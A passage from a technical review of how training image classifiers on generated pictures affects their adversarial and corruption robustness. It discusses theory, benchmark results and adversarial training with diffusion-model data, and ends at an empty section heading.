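For real pictures of class +1, the total averages 1 + 250 × 0 = 1, and its standard deviation is √(1² + (250 × 0.02)²), or about 5.1, so the total is positive for only about 58% of them. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can lower the total by 0.1 + 250 × 0.1 = 25.1. This brings the average down to −24.1 and makes the rule almost always wrong. A rule learned from real data ignores B, so it is right 84% of the time without the attack and 82% of the time with it.

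Suppose the developer uses adversarial training on the generated data, with a budget of 0.1. The attack during training can shift B's average from 0.1 to 0. B then adds only noise, so its best weight is zero, and the rule is the same as the one learned from real data. If the training budget is only 0.05, B still averages 0.05 under attack and keeps a weight of about 132. Even against attacks with that same budget, this rule scores only 2% on real pictures. In this example, adversarial training removes the weakness only if its budget is at least as large as the artefact.

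If B instead averages 0.1 in every generated picture, whatever the class, its best weight is zero and it does no harm.

| Training data and method | Weight on B (A = 1) | Accuracy on real data | Accuracy under attack at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 250 | 58% | Near 0% |
| Half generated, half real | 17 | 83% | 22% |
| Real | 0 | 84% | 82% |
| Generated, adversarial training at 0.05 | 132 | 64% | Near 0% |
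| Generated, adversarial training at 0.1 | 0 | 84% | 82% |
| Generated, artefact equal in both classes | 0 | 84% | 82% |

The row for mixed data, which assumes a least-squares fit, shows that adding real data can restore clean accuracy but not much robustness. Clean accuracy can also be misleading when all the training data is generated. If B's standard deviation in real pictures were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the rule learned from generated data would score 81% on real pictures but still fail almost completely under attack.

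A small change to the example shows how too little noise in the training data can weaken a model even without an artefact. Suppose B is a genuine feature that averages ±0.1 in both kinds of data, but its standard deviation is 0.1 in real pictures and 0.02 in generated ones. A rule learned from real data gives B a weight of 10 and scores 92%, or 74% under attack. A rule learned from generated data still gives B a weight of 250 and scores 85%, or 51% under attack.

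The main example probably exaggerates the harm, because its real data has no non-robust features. Deep networks also don't find the best linear rule. But the example shows that premises 1–3 can lead to the conclusion, and that the result depends on the size of the artefact, its relation to the label and the training method.

### A limit on how far robustness can differ

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a limit on how much one classifier's robustness can differ between real and generated data. They measure robustness as the average distance from a picture to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong:

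Rob(h, D) = average over (x, y) from D of [ min distance from x to any x′ with h(x′) ≠ y ]

Here h is the classifier and D is the data distribution. A picture that h already misclassifies counts as 0. Unlike robust accuracy, this average does not use a fixed budget.

The limit depends on the conditional Wasserstein distance between the two kinds of data. Imagine pairing every real picture of a dog with a generated picture of a dog, and choosing the pairs so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. That average is the Wasserstein distance for dogs. The conditional Wasserstein distance, cwd, is the average of these distances over all classes, weighted by how common each class is. If the classes are equally common in the real and generated data, then for any classifier h

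| Rob(h, real) − Rob(h, generated) | ≤ cwd(real, generated)

The proof uses these pairs. If a real picture is 2 away from its generated partner, and the partner is 5 away from its nearest misclassified input, then that input is at most 2 + 5 = 7 away from the real picture. The real picture's nearest misclassified input is therefore at most 7 away. Averaging over all the pairs shows that robustness on real data is at most robustness on generated data plus cwd. Swapping the two kinds of data gives the limit in the other direction.

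Sehwag and colleagues also showed that no smaller limit would hold in every case. For any classifier, they could construct a second distribution that reaches the limit by moving each picture partway towards its nearest error. If a share p of the training data is real, the distance between the mixture and the real data is at most (1 − p) × cwd. They note that real pictures are usually a small share of such mixtures, so including them barely changes the guarantee.

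The argument about generated data needs a comparison between two classifiers, which the theorem does not provide. In the worked example, if the distance between two pictures is the larger of the changes in A and B, the real and generated data differ by a cwd of 0.1. The rule that relies on the artefact has an average robustness of 0.104 on generated data and 0.010 on real data, a difference of 0.093, which is just within the theorem's limit. The rule learned from real data has an average robustness of 1.08 on both. Both rules satisfy the theorem, even though their average robustness on real data differs by a factor of about 100.

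The theorem also guarantees very little when robustness is already tiny. For the rule with the artefact, the guaranteed robustness on real data is only 0.104 − 0.1 = 0.004. As an invented example, suppose cwd is 5/255 for pictures. A classifier with an average robustness of 20/255 on generated pictures must then have at least 15/255 on real ones, but a classifier with 1/255 could have none. The theorem can therefore help explain why adversarial training on generated pictures might work on real ones, but it guarantees almost nothing about standard training.

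It also leaves out another way robustness can be lost. A classifier may be less robust on new pictures from a generator than on the pictures from that generator it was trained on. Sehwag and colleagues treat this as a separate penalty and add it to the one for mismatch.

### Measuring the distance with a detector under attack

The conditional Wasserstein distance (cwd) is hard to calculate from a sample of pictures, and an ordinary detector is a poor substitute for it. In the earlier example, where a generator always makes 20 particular brightness values even, a detector is almost never wrong, but the cwd could be tiny because no value would have to change by more than 1/255.

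Sehwag and colleagues therefore attack the detector. Their measure, ARC, starts from the robust accuracy of the best possible detector at a budget ε, written R(ε), and adds up the amount by which it beats guessing over all budgets:

ARC = ∫ ( R(ε) − ½ ) dε, from ε = 0 upwards

Suppose every generated picture is a distance c from its real partner and the two kinds are otherwise easy to tell apart. The detector can be perfect until the attacker's budget reaches c/2, when the attacker can move both pictures to the midpoint and the detector does no better than chance. The area, ARC, is therefore c/2 × ½ = c/4. In general, Sehwag and colleagues proved that cwd is at least four times ARC. A large ARC therefore means that the real and generated data are far apart, but a small ARC doesn't prove that they are close.

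To test the measure, Sehwag and colleagues generated a million CIFAR-10-style pictures with each of seven generators. DDPM is a diffusion model, and the others are GANs. They adversarially trained one classifier on each set and measured its robust accuracy on real pictures. To estimate ARC, they trained ResNet-18 detectors at a range of budgets. The table also gives FID, for which lower scores are better, and the accuracy of a small, four-layer detector without any attack.

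| Generator | Four-layer detector | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 97.0% | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 99.1% | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 99.9% | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 99.7% | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 94.6% | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 99.8% | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 99.7% | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

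ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, which neither FID nor the small detector did. The detector was least accurate on pictures from DiffCrBigGAN, which came fifth for robustness. It recognised DDPM's pictures 97.0% of the time, so they do have regularities, but Sehwag and colleagues found that very small perturbations made them almost impossible to tell from real ones. An attacker can therefore erase these regularities with very small changes, and a classifier trained to resist larger changes gains little by relying on them.

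Seven generators are a small sample, and label quality may have influenced the ranking. DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN produce pictures without labels, so Sehwag and colleagues labelled them with a classifier that is 99.0% accurate on real CIFAR-10 test pictures. The other four generators make pictures of a requested class, but the pictures may not always match the request. The three classifier-labelled sets took three of the top four places for robustness. With standard training, they also gave higher clean accuracy (92.3–94.8%) than the other four (84.9–91.2%). ARC doesn't measure label quality because it compares pictures without their labels, so a generator that was perfect except for swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" would have an ARC of zero.

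A comparison within a single generator is less open to this objection. Sehwag and colleagues sorted six million DDPM pictures into ten equal groups by how easily a detector could tell them from real pictures under a small attack. They then adversarially trained a classifier on each group together with the real training pictures. Robust accuracy was up to 4 percentage points higher with the group hardest to tell from real pictures than with the easiest group.

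## Tests of image models trained only on generated images

Sehwag and colleagues mostly trained their classifiers to resist attacks, but any harm from a generator's patterns should be easier to see in models with standard training. The most direct evidence on such models is a benchmark by Singh and colleagues, who attacked four models trained only on generated images and nine trained on real ones.

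### Four models under attack

All four models were trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion, but with different methods. Two of them, SynResNet50 and SynViT-B, are ordinary classifiers trained with labels. For SynResNet50, the developers generated 1.2 million images from prompts that combined an ImageNet class name with a broader category and a place (for example, a beagle, a dog, inside a kitchen). For SynViT-B, the prompt was just the class name. In both cases, the class name was also the image's label.

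SynCLR is self-supervised, meaning it learned without class labels. Its developers generated several pictures from each caption, then trained the network to produce similar lists of numbers for pictures that share a caption and different lists for pictures that don't. The network cannot name objects by itself, so Singh and colleagues added one final layer that converts the numbers into ImageNet classes. They fitted this layer on real ImageNet photographs, and did the same for MoCo v3, MAE and DINOv2, which are self-supervised models trained on real pictures.

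The fourth model, SynCLIP, uses CLIP's method of learning to match pictures with captions. It classifies a picture by choosing the class name that matches best, so it needs no extra layer.

Singh and colleagues attacked every model with FGSM and 20-step PGD, both with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The table gives relative robustness as a percentage. It leaves out Swin-B and ConvNeXt, two classifiers trained on real images, which scored 28.5% and 20.5% under PGD.

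| Model | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Relative robustness, FGSM | Relative robustness, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1% | 16.7% | 33.6% | 20.9% |
| SynResNet50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.8% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 26.6% |
| SynViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 5.1% | 17.3% | 9.9% |
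| DeiT | 1.2 million real | 84.6% | 35.5% | 62.9% | 42.0% |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.3% | 6.3% | 12.8% | 9.2% |
| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| MoCo v3 | 1.2 million real | 76.7% | 9.1% | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| MAE | 1.2 million real | 67.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million real | 84.5% | 18.7% | 22.6% | 22.1% |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 6.2% | 9.1% | 7.7% |

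ResNet50, ViT-B and CLIP each have a counterpart that shares its architecture but was trained on generated images. In all three pairs, the counterpart had lower relative robustness under PGD attacks, by a factor of about 7 for ResNet50, 2.7 for ViT-B and 2.5 for CLIP.

The results for self-supervised models are less clear. SynCLR was less robust than MoCo v3 and DINOv2 but much more robust than MAE, which learned from real photographs. SynCLR also had higher clean accuracy than MoCo v3, so poor overall performance cannot explain its lower robustness.

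Fitting SynCLR's final layer on real photographs may have partly protected the model. A pattern that predicts the label only in generated pictures doesn't help classify real photographs, so a layer fitted on real photographs is unlikely to give it much weight. The two ordinary classifiers had no such layer, and they show the largest gaps in percentage points. But SynCLR also had by far the largest training set and a different training method, so the benchmark cannot show which of these differences mattered.

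### How fair the comparison is

Singh and colleagues compared models that other people had already trained. The classifiers trained on real images came from a public software library, and those trained on generated images came from research papers. The two models in each pair therefore share a network design but may have been trained differently, for example for longer or with different cropping and recolouring of the pictures.

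Training recipes can greatly affect robustness. DeiT and ViT-B are both transformers trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, but their relative robustness under PGD was 42.0% and 26.6%, respectively. MAE, which was trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, scored 2.0%. Differences of 15 points or more can evidently arise without generated data. For comparison, the gap between ResNet50 and SynResNet50 is 18 points.

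SynViT-B also had a larger training set than ViT-B, with about 13 times as many pictures. Singh and colleagues give the size of SynViT-B's training set as about 1 million pictures where they describe the set-up and 16 million elsewhere. The 16 million figure is correct, because in a separate experiment they tested versions of the model trained on 1, 4, 8 and 16 million pictures, and only the 16-million version matches the clean accuracy of 51% in the main table.

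SynViT-B's larger training set probably narrowed the robustness gap rather than causing it. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a study of 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, found that robustness rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. Its tests used random changes, masks and corruptions rather than gradient attacks, so the relationship may not hold exactly for them.

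The attacks are a more serious weakness. Singh and colleagues used only one budget and did not use AutoAttack. A small budget was sensible because classifiers with standard training can drop to zero robust accuracy under a larger one. Their PGD attack also seems to have missed some adversarial examples. It should do at least as much damage as FGSM, which takes only one step, but MAE classified 1.34% of the pictures correctly under PGD and only 0.67% under FGSM.

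This matters because robust accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. If PGD worked less well on ResNet50 than on SynResNet50, a stronger attack could lower ResNet50's 16.7% considerably, while SynResNet50's 1.3% could fall by at most 1.3 points. Part of the measured gap would then be due to the attack.

### The CLIP models as a control

Singh and colleagues also tested CLIP models that a single research group had trained on real pictures, generated pictures or a random mixture of both. The total number of training pictures is the same within each row of the table below. The first figure in each cell is clean accuracy and the second is relative robustness under FGSM at 1/255.

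| Training pictures | Real | Generated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 55%, 9% | 47%, 5% | 56%, 9% |
| 128 million | 60%, 7% | 51%, 3% | 62%, 8% |
| 256 million | 65%, 10% | 54%, 4% | 65%, 10% |
| 371 million | 66%, 12% | 55%, 4% | 66%, 12% |

In the study's best-controlled comparison, the models trained only on generated pictures were the most fragile at every training-set size. With 371 million pictures, the difference was a factor of three.

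Lower accuracy on unaltered pictures doesn't alone explain the gap in robustness. In the table, the model trained on 64 million real pictures and the one trained on 371 million generated pictures both classified 55% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Their relative robustness was 9% and 4%, so under attack the first still classified about 5% of all test pictures correctly and the second about 2%.

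The figures are small, and differences of a point or two may be chance. Relative robustness for real pictures fell from 9% to 7% when the number of pictures doubled, but the gap between real and generated pictures is at least four points in every row. However, the attack was FGSM, the weaker of the two that Singh and colleagues used.

The models also differ in their training captions, which CLIP learns from along with the pictures. A language model wrote the captions for the generated pictures, starting from a class name or other concept and a randomly chosen place. Captions collected from the web are probably more varied, so part of the gap could come from the text. A test that used the same captions for both kinds of picture would rule this out.

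### Noise, blur and compression

Singh and colleagues ran other tests on the same models, which give some indirect evidence about which of the four mechanisms from the previous section is at work. One set of tests used corruptions, meaning damage such as noise or blur that no attacker designed. The table shows how much of its accuracy on clean images each model kept on corrupted ones. Shot noise is the random speckle a camera produces in poor light, and the last column is an average over ten corruptions.

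| Model | Shot noise | JPEG compression | Near-focus blur | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 70% | 59% | 81% | 66% |
| SynResNet50 | 12% | 17% | 64% | 34% |
| ViT-B | 75% | 65% | 82% | 70% |
| SynViT-B | 57% | 41% | 67% | 50% |
| CLIP | 65% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| SynCLIP | 36% | 30% | 63% | 43% |
| MoCo v3 | 75% | 67% | 85% | 71% |
| SynCLR | 54% | 49% | 84% | 62% |

The models trained on generated pictures lost more accuracy than their counterparts. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because real photographs already contain noise, blur and compression damage, which a model trained on them learns to handle, while generated pictures are mostly clean. The results for SynCLR and MoCo v3 fit this explanation well. The two did almost equally well on blur that depends on distance, but SynCLR lost far more accuracy to shot noise. Missing sensor noise can't be the whole explanation,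 though, because models trained on generated pictures also did badly under motion blur, where SynResNet50 kept only 13% of its clean accuracy.

Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, found the same weakness in a better-controlled experiment. They trained five network designs from scratch on 1.3 million real pictures, on 1.3 million pictures from Stable Diffusion, or on both sets. On the most severely corrupted pictures, accuracy was 20.5% after training on real pictures, 3.3% after training on generated ones and 21.75% after training on both. The classifiers trained only on generated pictures were about 30% accurate on uncorrupted pictures, so they kept roughly a tenth of their accuracy under the most severe corruption, while those trained on real pictures kept about a quarter.

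Bansal and Grover also report that training on generated pictures alone raised "effective robustness" to corruption by 25.5 points, which seems to contradict this, but the apparent gain means very little. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the altered pictures minus the accuracy predicted from its clean accuracy by a straight line fitted to ordinary classifiers. The model's accuracy on the altered pictures was 3.3%, so the line must have predicted −22.2%, which is impossible. The line evidently doesn't hold for classifiers with such low clean accuracy.

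Weakness against corruptions does not by itself explain weakness against attacks, because random noise does far less damage than changes of the same size that an attacker has chosen. Singh and colleagues' experiments with prompts suggest that the two weaknesses can come apart. They tested versions of SynViT-B trained on 16 million pictures from three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Accuracy kept under corruption | Relative robustness, FGSM |
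|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 51% | 42% | 17% |
| Class name with a generated caption | 60% | 44% | 17% |
| One of 80 templates containing the class name | 55% | 54% | 18% |

The templates come from the developers of CLIP. Bansal and Grover print the full list, which includes "a blurry photo", "a pixelated photo" and "a jpeg corrupted photo" of the object. Training on pictures generated from these templates made the model much more robust to image corruption but had almost no effect on its resistance to FGSM. Captions raised clean accuracy by nine points but also left resistance to FGSM unchanged.

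The absence of damaged pictures from the training data probably explains much of these models' weakness against corruption but less of their weakness against attacks. This is not conclusive, because a "blurry" picture from Stable Diffusion may still lack the fine random noise of a real sensor.

### Lack of variety

Training on more generated pictures did little to improve robustness. With class names as prompts, SynViT-B's relative robustness under FGSM rose from 14% with 1 million pictures to 18% with 4 million, and was 17% with larger sets. SynCLIP's relative robustness did not rise between 64 million and 371 million pictures, while that of the CLIP models trained on real pictures rose from 9% to 12%.

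A generator that keeps producing similar pictures would have this effect, because extra pictures would add little new. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured such a tendency in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*. They divided the real pictures of each class into two groups. The first held every picture that was the closest match for at least one other picture in its class, and so contained the more typical pictures. The second held the rest. Generated pictures resembled the first group more than the second, even though the generators had trained on both.

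Liu and colleagues then selected generated pictures that were realistic but less repetitive. On CIFAR-10, a classifier reached 95% accuracy with 300,000 selected pictures, but needed about 500,000 when the pictures were chosen at random. In larger tests, which combined generated pictures with real ones, selection also improved accuracy on corrupted pictures. Liu and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks, so the link between low variety and vulnerability to adversarial examples remains an inference.

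### Evidence about learned artefacts

Singh and colleagues tested whether models rely more on shape or texture, using about 1,200 pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A model that classifies that picture as a cat is relying on shape. The models trained on generated pictures tended to rely more on shape than those trained on real pictures, and SynCLIP did so more than any other model in the benchmark. If these models had learned to rely on a generator's errors in fine detail, one might expect them to rely more on texture instead.

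Bansal and Grover's results on drawings support the same conclusion. Their ResNeXt-50 network had a clean accuracy of 78.4% when trained on real pictures and 32.4% when trained on generated ones. On sketches of the same objects, the two versions scored 25.0% and 21.6%. The version trained on generated pictures therefore kept two thirds of its accuracy on sketches, which have almost no natural texture, while the version trained on real pictures kept only a third. The prompts explain some of this difference, because several of the 80 templates were for sketches or drawings.

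These findings are evidence against the simple explanation that generated pictures teach a model to rely on texture. But the conflict test measures only how a model responds to visible textures such as fur and skin, so a classifier that relies more on shape than on visible texture could still be sensitive to artefacts too faint to see, such as a grid.

The mixed CLIP models are stronger evidence against artefacts as the main cause. In the previous section's worked example, mixing real data with generated data restored clean accuracy but not much robustness, because the model kept using the artefact. But at every size, the mixed CLIP models' relative robustness is within one percentage point of that of the models trained on real pictures, even though generated pictures replaced some of the real ones.

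A deep network is more complicated than the linear rule in the example, and FGSM may have missed some failures. Still, if strong artefacts caused the gap, the model trained on the mixture should have been at least somewhat more fragile. The result fits better with a lack of variety or noise in the generated images, which the real pictures in the mixture would supply.

Generated images may also have wrong labels. Bansal and Grover asked 20 people whether pictures showed the intended object. They said yes 96% of the time for real pictures and 86% of the time for pictures generated from class names. The survey used only ten pictures of each kind, so the true error rate could be quite different. Wrong labels do most harm when a classifier trains until it fits them, as in Nakkiran's experiment, but Singh and colleagues did not measure how many wrong labels their models fitted.

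None of these experiments directly tests a mechanism. A direct test could remove artefacts from the training pictures and repeat the attack, or attack the same models on new generated pictures.

### Two smaller studies

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, seem at first to have found the opposite of Singh and colleagues. They trained a small network to recognise German traffic signs using only 43 standard drawings, one per sign, which a program tilted, blurred and placed on varied backgrounds. The network correctly classified 95.9% of real photographs of signs. Under attack, it remained far more accurate than a network of the same design trained on real photographs, whose accuracy fell to zero.

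The reason is probably the method rather than the source of the pictures. Jin and Rinard used PGD to alter the training pictures, which is a form of adversarial training, and reused earlier training pictures as distracting backgrounds. When they left out either step, the network was much less resistant to the strongest attacks. The attacks also changed only the background around the sign, and the test pictures were rendered too, which put the network trained on photographs at a disadvantage even before any attack. Rendered pictures also carry none of the patterns that a trained generator leaves. The study shows that a developer who controls every part of a picture can teach a model to ignore the background, but it has little bearing on pictures from Stable Diffusion.

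In a student journal paper, *How Does Training on Synthetic Data Affect Adversarial Robustness*, Pillai and Bair (2025) compared real and generated training data. They used Stable Diffusion to make variations of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from a collection of car photographs. They then attacked the trained classifiers using FGSM with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The two collections gave opposite results.

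| Pictures | Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Real | 98.65% | 17.85% |
| Digits | Generated | 97.45% | 12.65% |
| Cars | Real | 76.57% | 3.54% |
| Cars | Generated | 96.88% | 22.90% |

The digit results agree with those of Singh and colleagues, at nearly equal clean accuracy, while the car results contradict them. But neither result is strong evidence. Both networks started from weights that other developers had already trained, so only the last stage of their training used generated pictures. The clean accuracy for cars is also suspicious, because the network trained on imitations of the training photographs scored 20 points higher on the same test than the one trained on the photographs themselves.

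Pillai and Bair say they made one adversarial example per class, which would be ten pictures for the digits. Accuracy on ten pictures can only be a multiple of 10%, so their figure of 17.85% must come from some other test set. When they mixed real and generated digits, robust accuracy was about 9.5% for most mixtures, lower than with either kind alone. This suggests chance plays a large part in these figures.

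### Newer generators and other kinds of data

Most of this evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion, and better-looking pictures have not made better training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* trained a ResNet-50 on pictures from each of a series of generators, then tested it on real pictures and on new pictures from the same generator.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on real pictures | Accuracy on new generated pictures |
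|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0% | Not tested |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Flux-dev | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifier trained on Qwen's pictures must have learned something that identifies the object in almost every Qwen picture but in very few photographs. This is relevant to premise 2 because the classifier evidently relied on features of the generated pictures that depend on the label. Those features could be faint artefacts, but they could also be patterns such as always showing an object from the same angle, which an attacker cannot reverse with a small perturbation.

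Odunlami and colleagues found another sign of how much generated and real pictures differ when they trained a network on generated pictures with correct labels and real pictures with wrong ones. The network did well on new generated pictures and badly on real ones, so a developer who tested it only on generated pictures would not have noticed the fault. This network was deliberately trained to fail on real pictures. The outcome was less extreme with ordinary training, where models that made fewer errors on generated pictures also tended to make fewer on real ones.

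A classifier that recognises only 9.9% of real pictures cannot have a robust accuracy above 9.9%, so the newer generators do worse by that measure even before any attack. Relative robustness could be higher or lower. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the attacks by Singh and colleagues on models trained with these generators. *GenSyn10* (2026) uses similar data, with 60,000 pictures from FLUX.2, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image, and tests 17 classifier designs. It measures how well those designs classify the pictures and whether they can recognise pictures from an unfamiliar generator as generated, not how well they withstand attacks.

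It is also unclear whether the gap extends beyond pictures of everyday objects. Developers of face recognition systems have a strong reason to use generated data, because real faces raise privacy problems. *Have I Seen You?* (2026) studied such systems and found that an outsider can tell which set of generated faces a model was trained on. That could help an attacker prepare, but it does not show that the model is easier to fool than one trained on real faces. Results on pictures are a poor guide to tabular data, such as medical or financial records, because a table has no pixels and an attacker may be able to change only a few of its entries.

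## Experiments that add generated data to adversarial training

Singh and colleagues attacked only models with standard training. In adversarial training, adding generated pictures usually makes a classifier harder to attack, in some experiments by nine percentage points or more. This is the strongest evidence against a general claim that generated data makes models fragile. Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

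### Why adversarial training needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an accurate one, even in a very simple statistical model and whatever the training method. Gowal and colleagues say the amount of data needed grows polynomially with the number of values in each input.

An invented example shows why. Suppose every picture has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10. Each value averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5. The developer reverses the sign of the training pictures from the second class, then averages all the training pictures to set the weight on each value. The attacker can change each value by 0.5.

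| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 22% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 93% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With one training picture, the weights are mostly noise. This does little harm on unaltered pictures, because the errors in thousands of weights largely cancel out. But an attacker can shift every pixel value in the direction opposite to its weight's sign, which makes the errors add up. To resist this attack, the developer needs many more training pictures to average out the noise.

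Adversarial training on a small dataset leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test pictures peaks and then falls, even though it keeps rising on the training pictures. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) report in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* that, in one experiment, robust accuracy on test pictures fell from a peak of 54.37% to 45.29% by the end of training. They note that researchers still debate the cause, but that many blame a shortage of data.

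### Adding pictures from a generator

More real pictures would help, but they are not always available. Gowal and colleagues instead tried to get more out of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and a generator on the 50,000 pictures.
2. Produce a million pictures with the generator, 100,000 per class, and label them with the ordinary classifier.
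3. Train a new classifier adversarially on both the real and the generated pictures.

The third step minimises a weighted sum of two adversarial losses:

α × average over real pictures of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
+ (1 − α) × average over generated pictures of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, c(x)) ]

Here α is the share of real pictures in each training batch, and c(x) is the ordinary classifier's label for a generated picture x. That classifier was 95.68% accurate on real test pictures.

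The best generator was DDPM, a diffusion model. With a million of its pictures, the robust accuracy of a network called WRN-28-10 rose from 54.44% to 60.73%. A larger network, WRN-70-16, reached 63.58% with a million pictures and 66.10% with 100 million, compared with a previous best of 57.14% for that network without extra real data. The networks given 100 million pictures also trained five times as long as those given a million, so the pictures may not account for the whole 8.96-point gain over the previous best.

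Weak attacks probably do not explain these results. Gowal and colleagues tested their models with AutoAttack and another attack that pushes pictures towards each wrong class in turn. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, found no failures that the gradient attacks had missed.

They also tried a much cruder generator. For each class, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training pictures and drew new pictures from it. The new pictures were extremely blurry, but adding them still raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was real. Adding them helped at every share of real pictures from 50% to 90%, but lowered robust accuracy at shares below 50%.

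The Gaussian pictures differ from real ones in obvious ways, so premise 1 is true of them. Each class has its own distribution, so these differences also correlate with the label, as premise 2 requires. The small gain shows that adding data with such regularities does not always make a classifier more fragile, at least when most of the training data is real and the training is adversarial.

### When generated pictures should help

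Gowal and colleagues also worked out conditions under which adversarial training on generated pictures alone would be as good as training on unlimited real ones. For a network of limited size, two conditions are sufficient:

- **Accurate labels:** the ordinary classifier labels every realistic picture correctly.
- **Accurate distribution:** the generator produces realistic pictures with the same probabilities as the real data.

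If the network has unlimited capacity, the second condition can give way to two weaker ones:

- **No adversarial samples:** the generator never produces a slightly altered version of a realistic picture that the ordinary classifier mislabels.
- **Full coverage:** every kind of realistic picture has some chance of appearing.

The proof for the unlimited network starts from the fact that it can reduce its adversarial loss on the generated pictures to zero. Those pictures cover all the realistic ones and have correct labels, and no nearby picture has a conflicting label, so the network's loss on real pictures must also be zero.

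To test how much label accuracy matters, Gowal and colleagues labelled the DDPM pictures with a worse classifier, which was 74.47% accurate. Robust accuracy was then 58.15% for WRN-28-10 and 59.83% for WRN-70-16, which is 2.6 and 3.8 points lower than with the better labels but still higher than with no generated pictures. Errors inherited from the classifier therefore did much less harm than the random wrong labels in Nakkiran's experiment, which used standard training.

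To test the other conditions, Gowal and colleagues treated pictures from the GAN BigGAN as the "real" data and trained on mixtures of BigGAN and Gaussian pictures. Robust accuracy improved as the share of BigGAN pictures grew, and differences between large and small networks shrank. They then kept 99% of the training pictures Gaussian and varied how many of the ten classes the remaining 1% covered. Better coverage helped large networks most. With all ten classes covered, WRN-70-16's robust accuracy was 17.37 points higher than that of the much smaller ResNet-18. Apparently, a large network can learn from a few realistic pictures among many poor ones, while a small one uses much of its capacity on the poor ones. They did not test the condition on adversarial samples separately, because violating it has the same effect as mislabelling pictures.

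If a generator put a faint grid on every dog, it would never produce one without it, so the generated data would not meet the coverage condition. Adversarial training can partly make up for this, because the attack used during training can remove any grid that fits within the perturbation budget, but it can't make up for a larger difference, such as a missing pose.

### Why diffusion models helped most

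Gowal and colleagues compared five sources of extra images for training a WRN-28-10 network, using the best mixing ratio for each source. They also took 10,000 images from each source and found each image's nearest neighbour among the other images from that source, 10,000 real training images and 10,000 real test images. If generated images followed the real distribution, about a third of them would have another generated image as their nearest neighbour. A much higher share means the generated images are too similar to one another or too far from the real ones.

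| Source of added pictures | FID (lower is better) | Nearest neighbour is from the same source | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, an autoencoder | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2, a GAN | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

DDPM did best even though StyleGAN2 has a better FID score. DDPM's pictures covered slightly more of the real test set and were less likely to resemble only each other. Ordinary ways of altering training pictures produce results that are too close to the originals. When Mixup blended two pictures, the result's nearest neighbour was a training picture 90% of the time, so Mixup added little new.

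Sehwag and colleagues also found that DDPM pictures helped more than GAN pictures. Adding 10 million DDPM pictures to the real ones raised the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 from 53.1% to 60.6% and its clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.0%. StyleGAN pictures raised clean accuracy to 86.0% but lowered robust accuracy to 52.5%, so generated data can do slight harm even in adversarial training. The ratio of real to generated data may partly explain this drop. Sehwag and colleagues used DDPM pictures to choose the weights, 0.4 for real and 0.6 for generated pictures, whereas Gowal and colleagues chose the best ratio for each generator.

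Sehwag and colleagues use their ARC results to explain DDPM's advantage. They found that very small perturbations can hide the regularities in DDPM's images, so adversarial training can stop a classifier from relying on those regularities.

The gains were smaller on ImageNet. With pictures 64 pixels wide and a budget of 2/255, DDPM pictures raised robust accuracy from 28.1% to 28.4%. In the study by Gowal and colleagues, which used full-size pictures and a budget of 4/255, five million DDPM pictures raised it from 44.44% to 45.30%. If generated data mainly makes up for a shortage of real data, it should help less on ImageNet, which has over a million real training pictures. The gains may also be smaller because ImageNet pictures are harder to generate.

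### Better generators and more pictures

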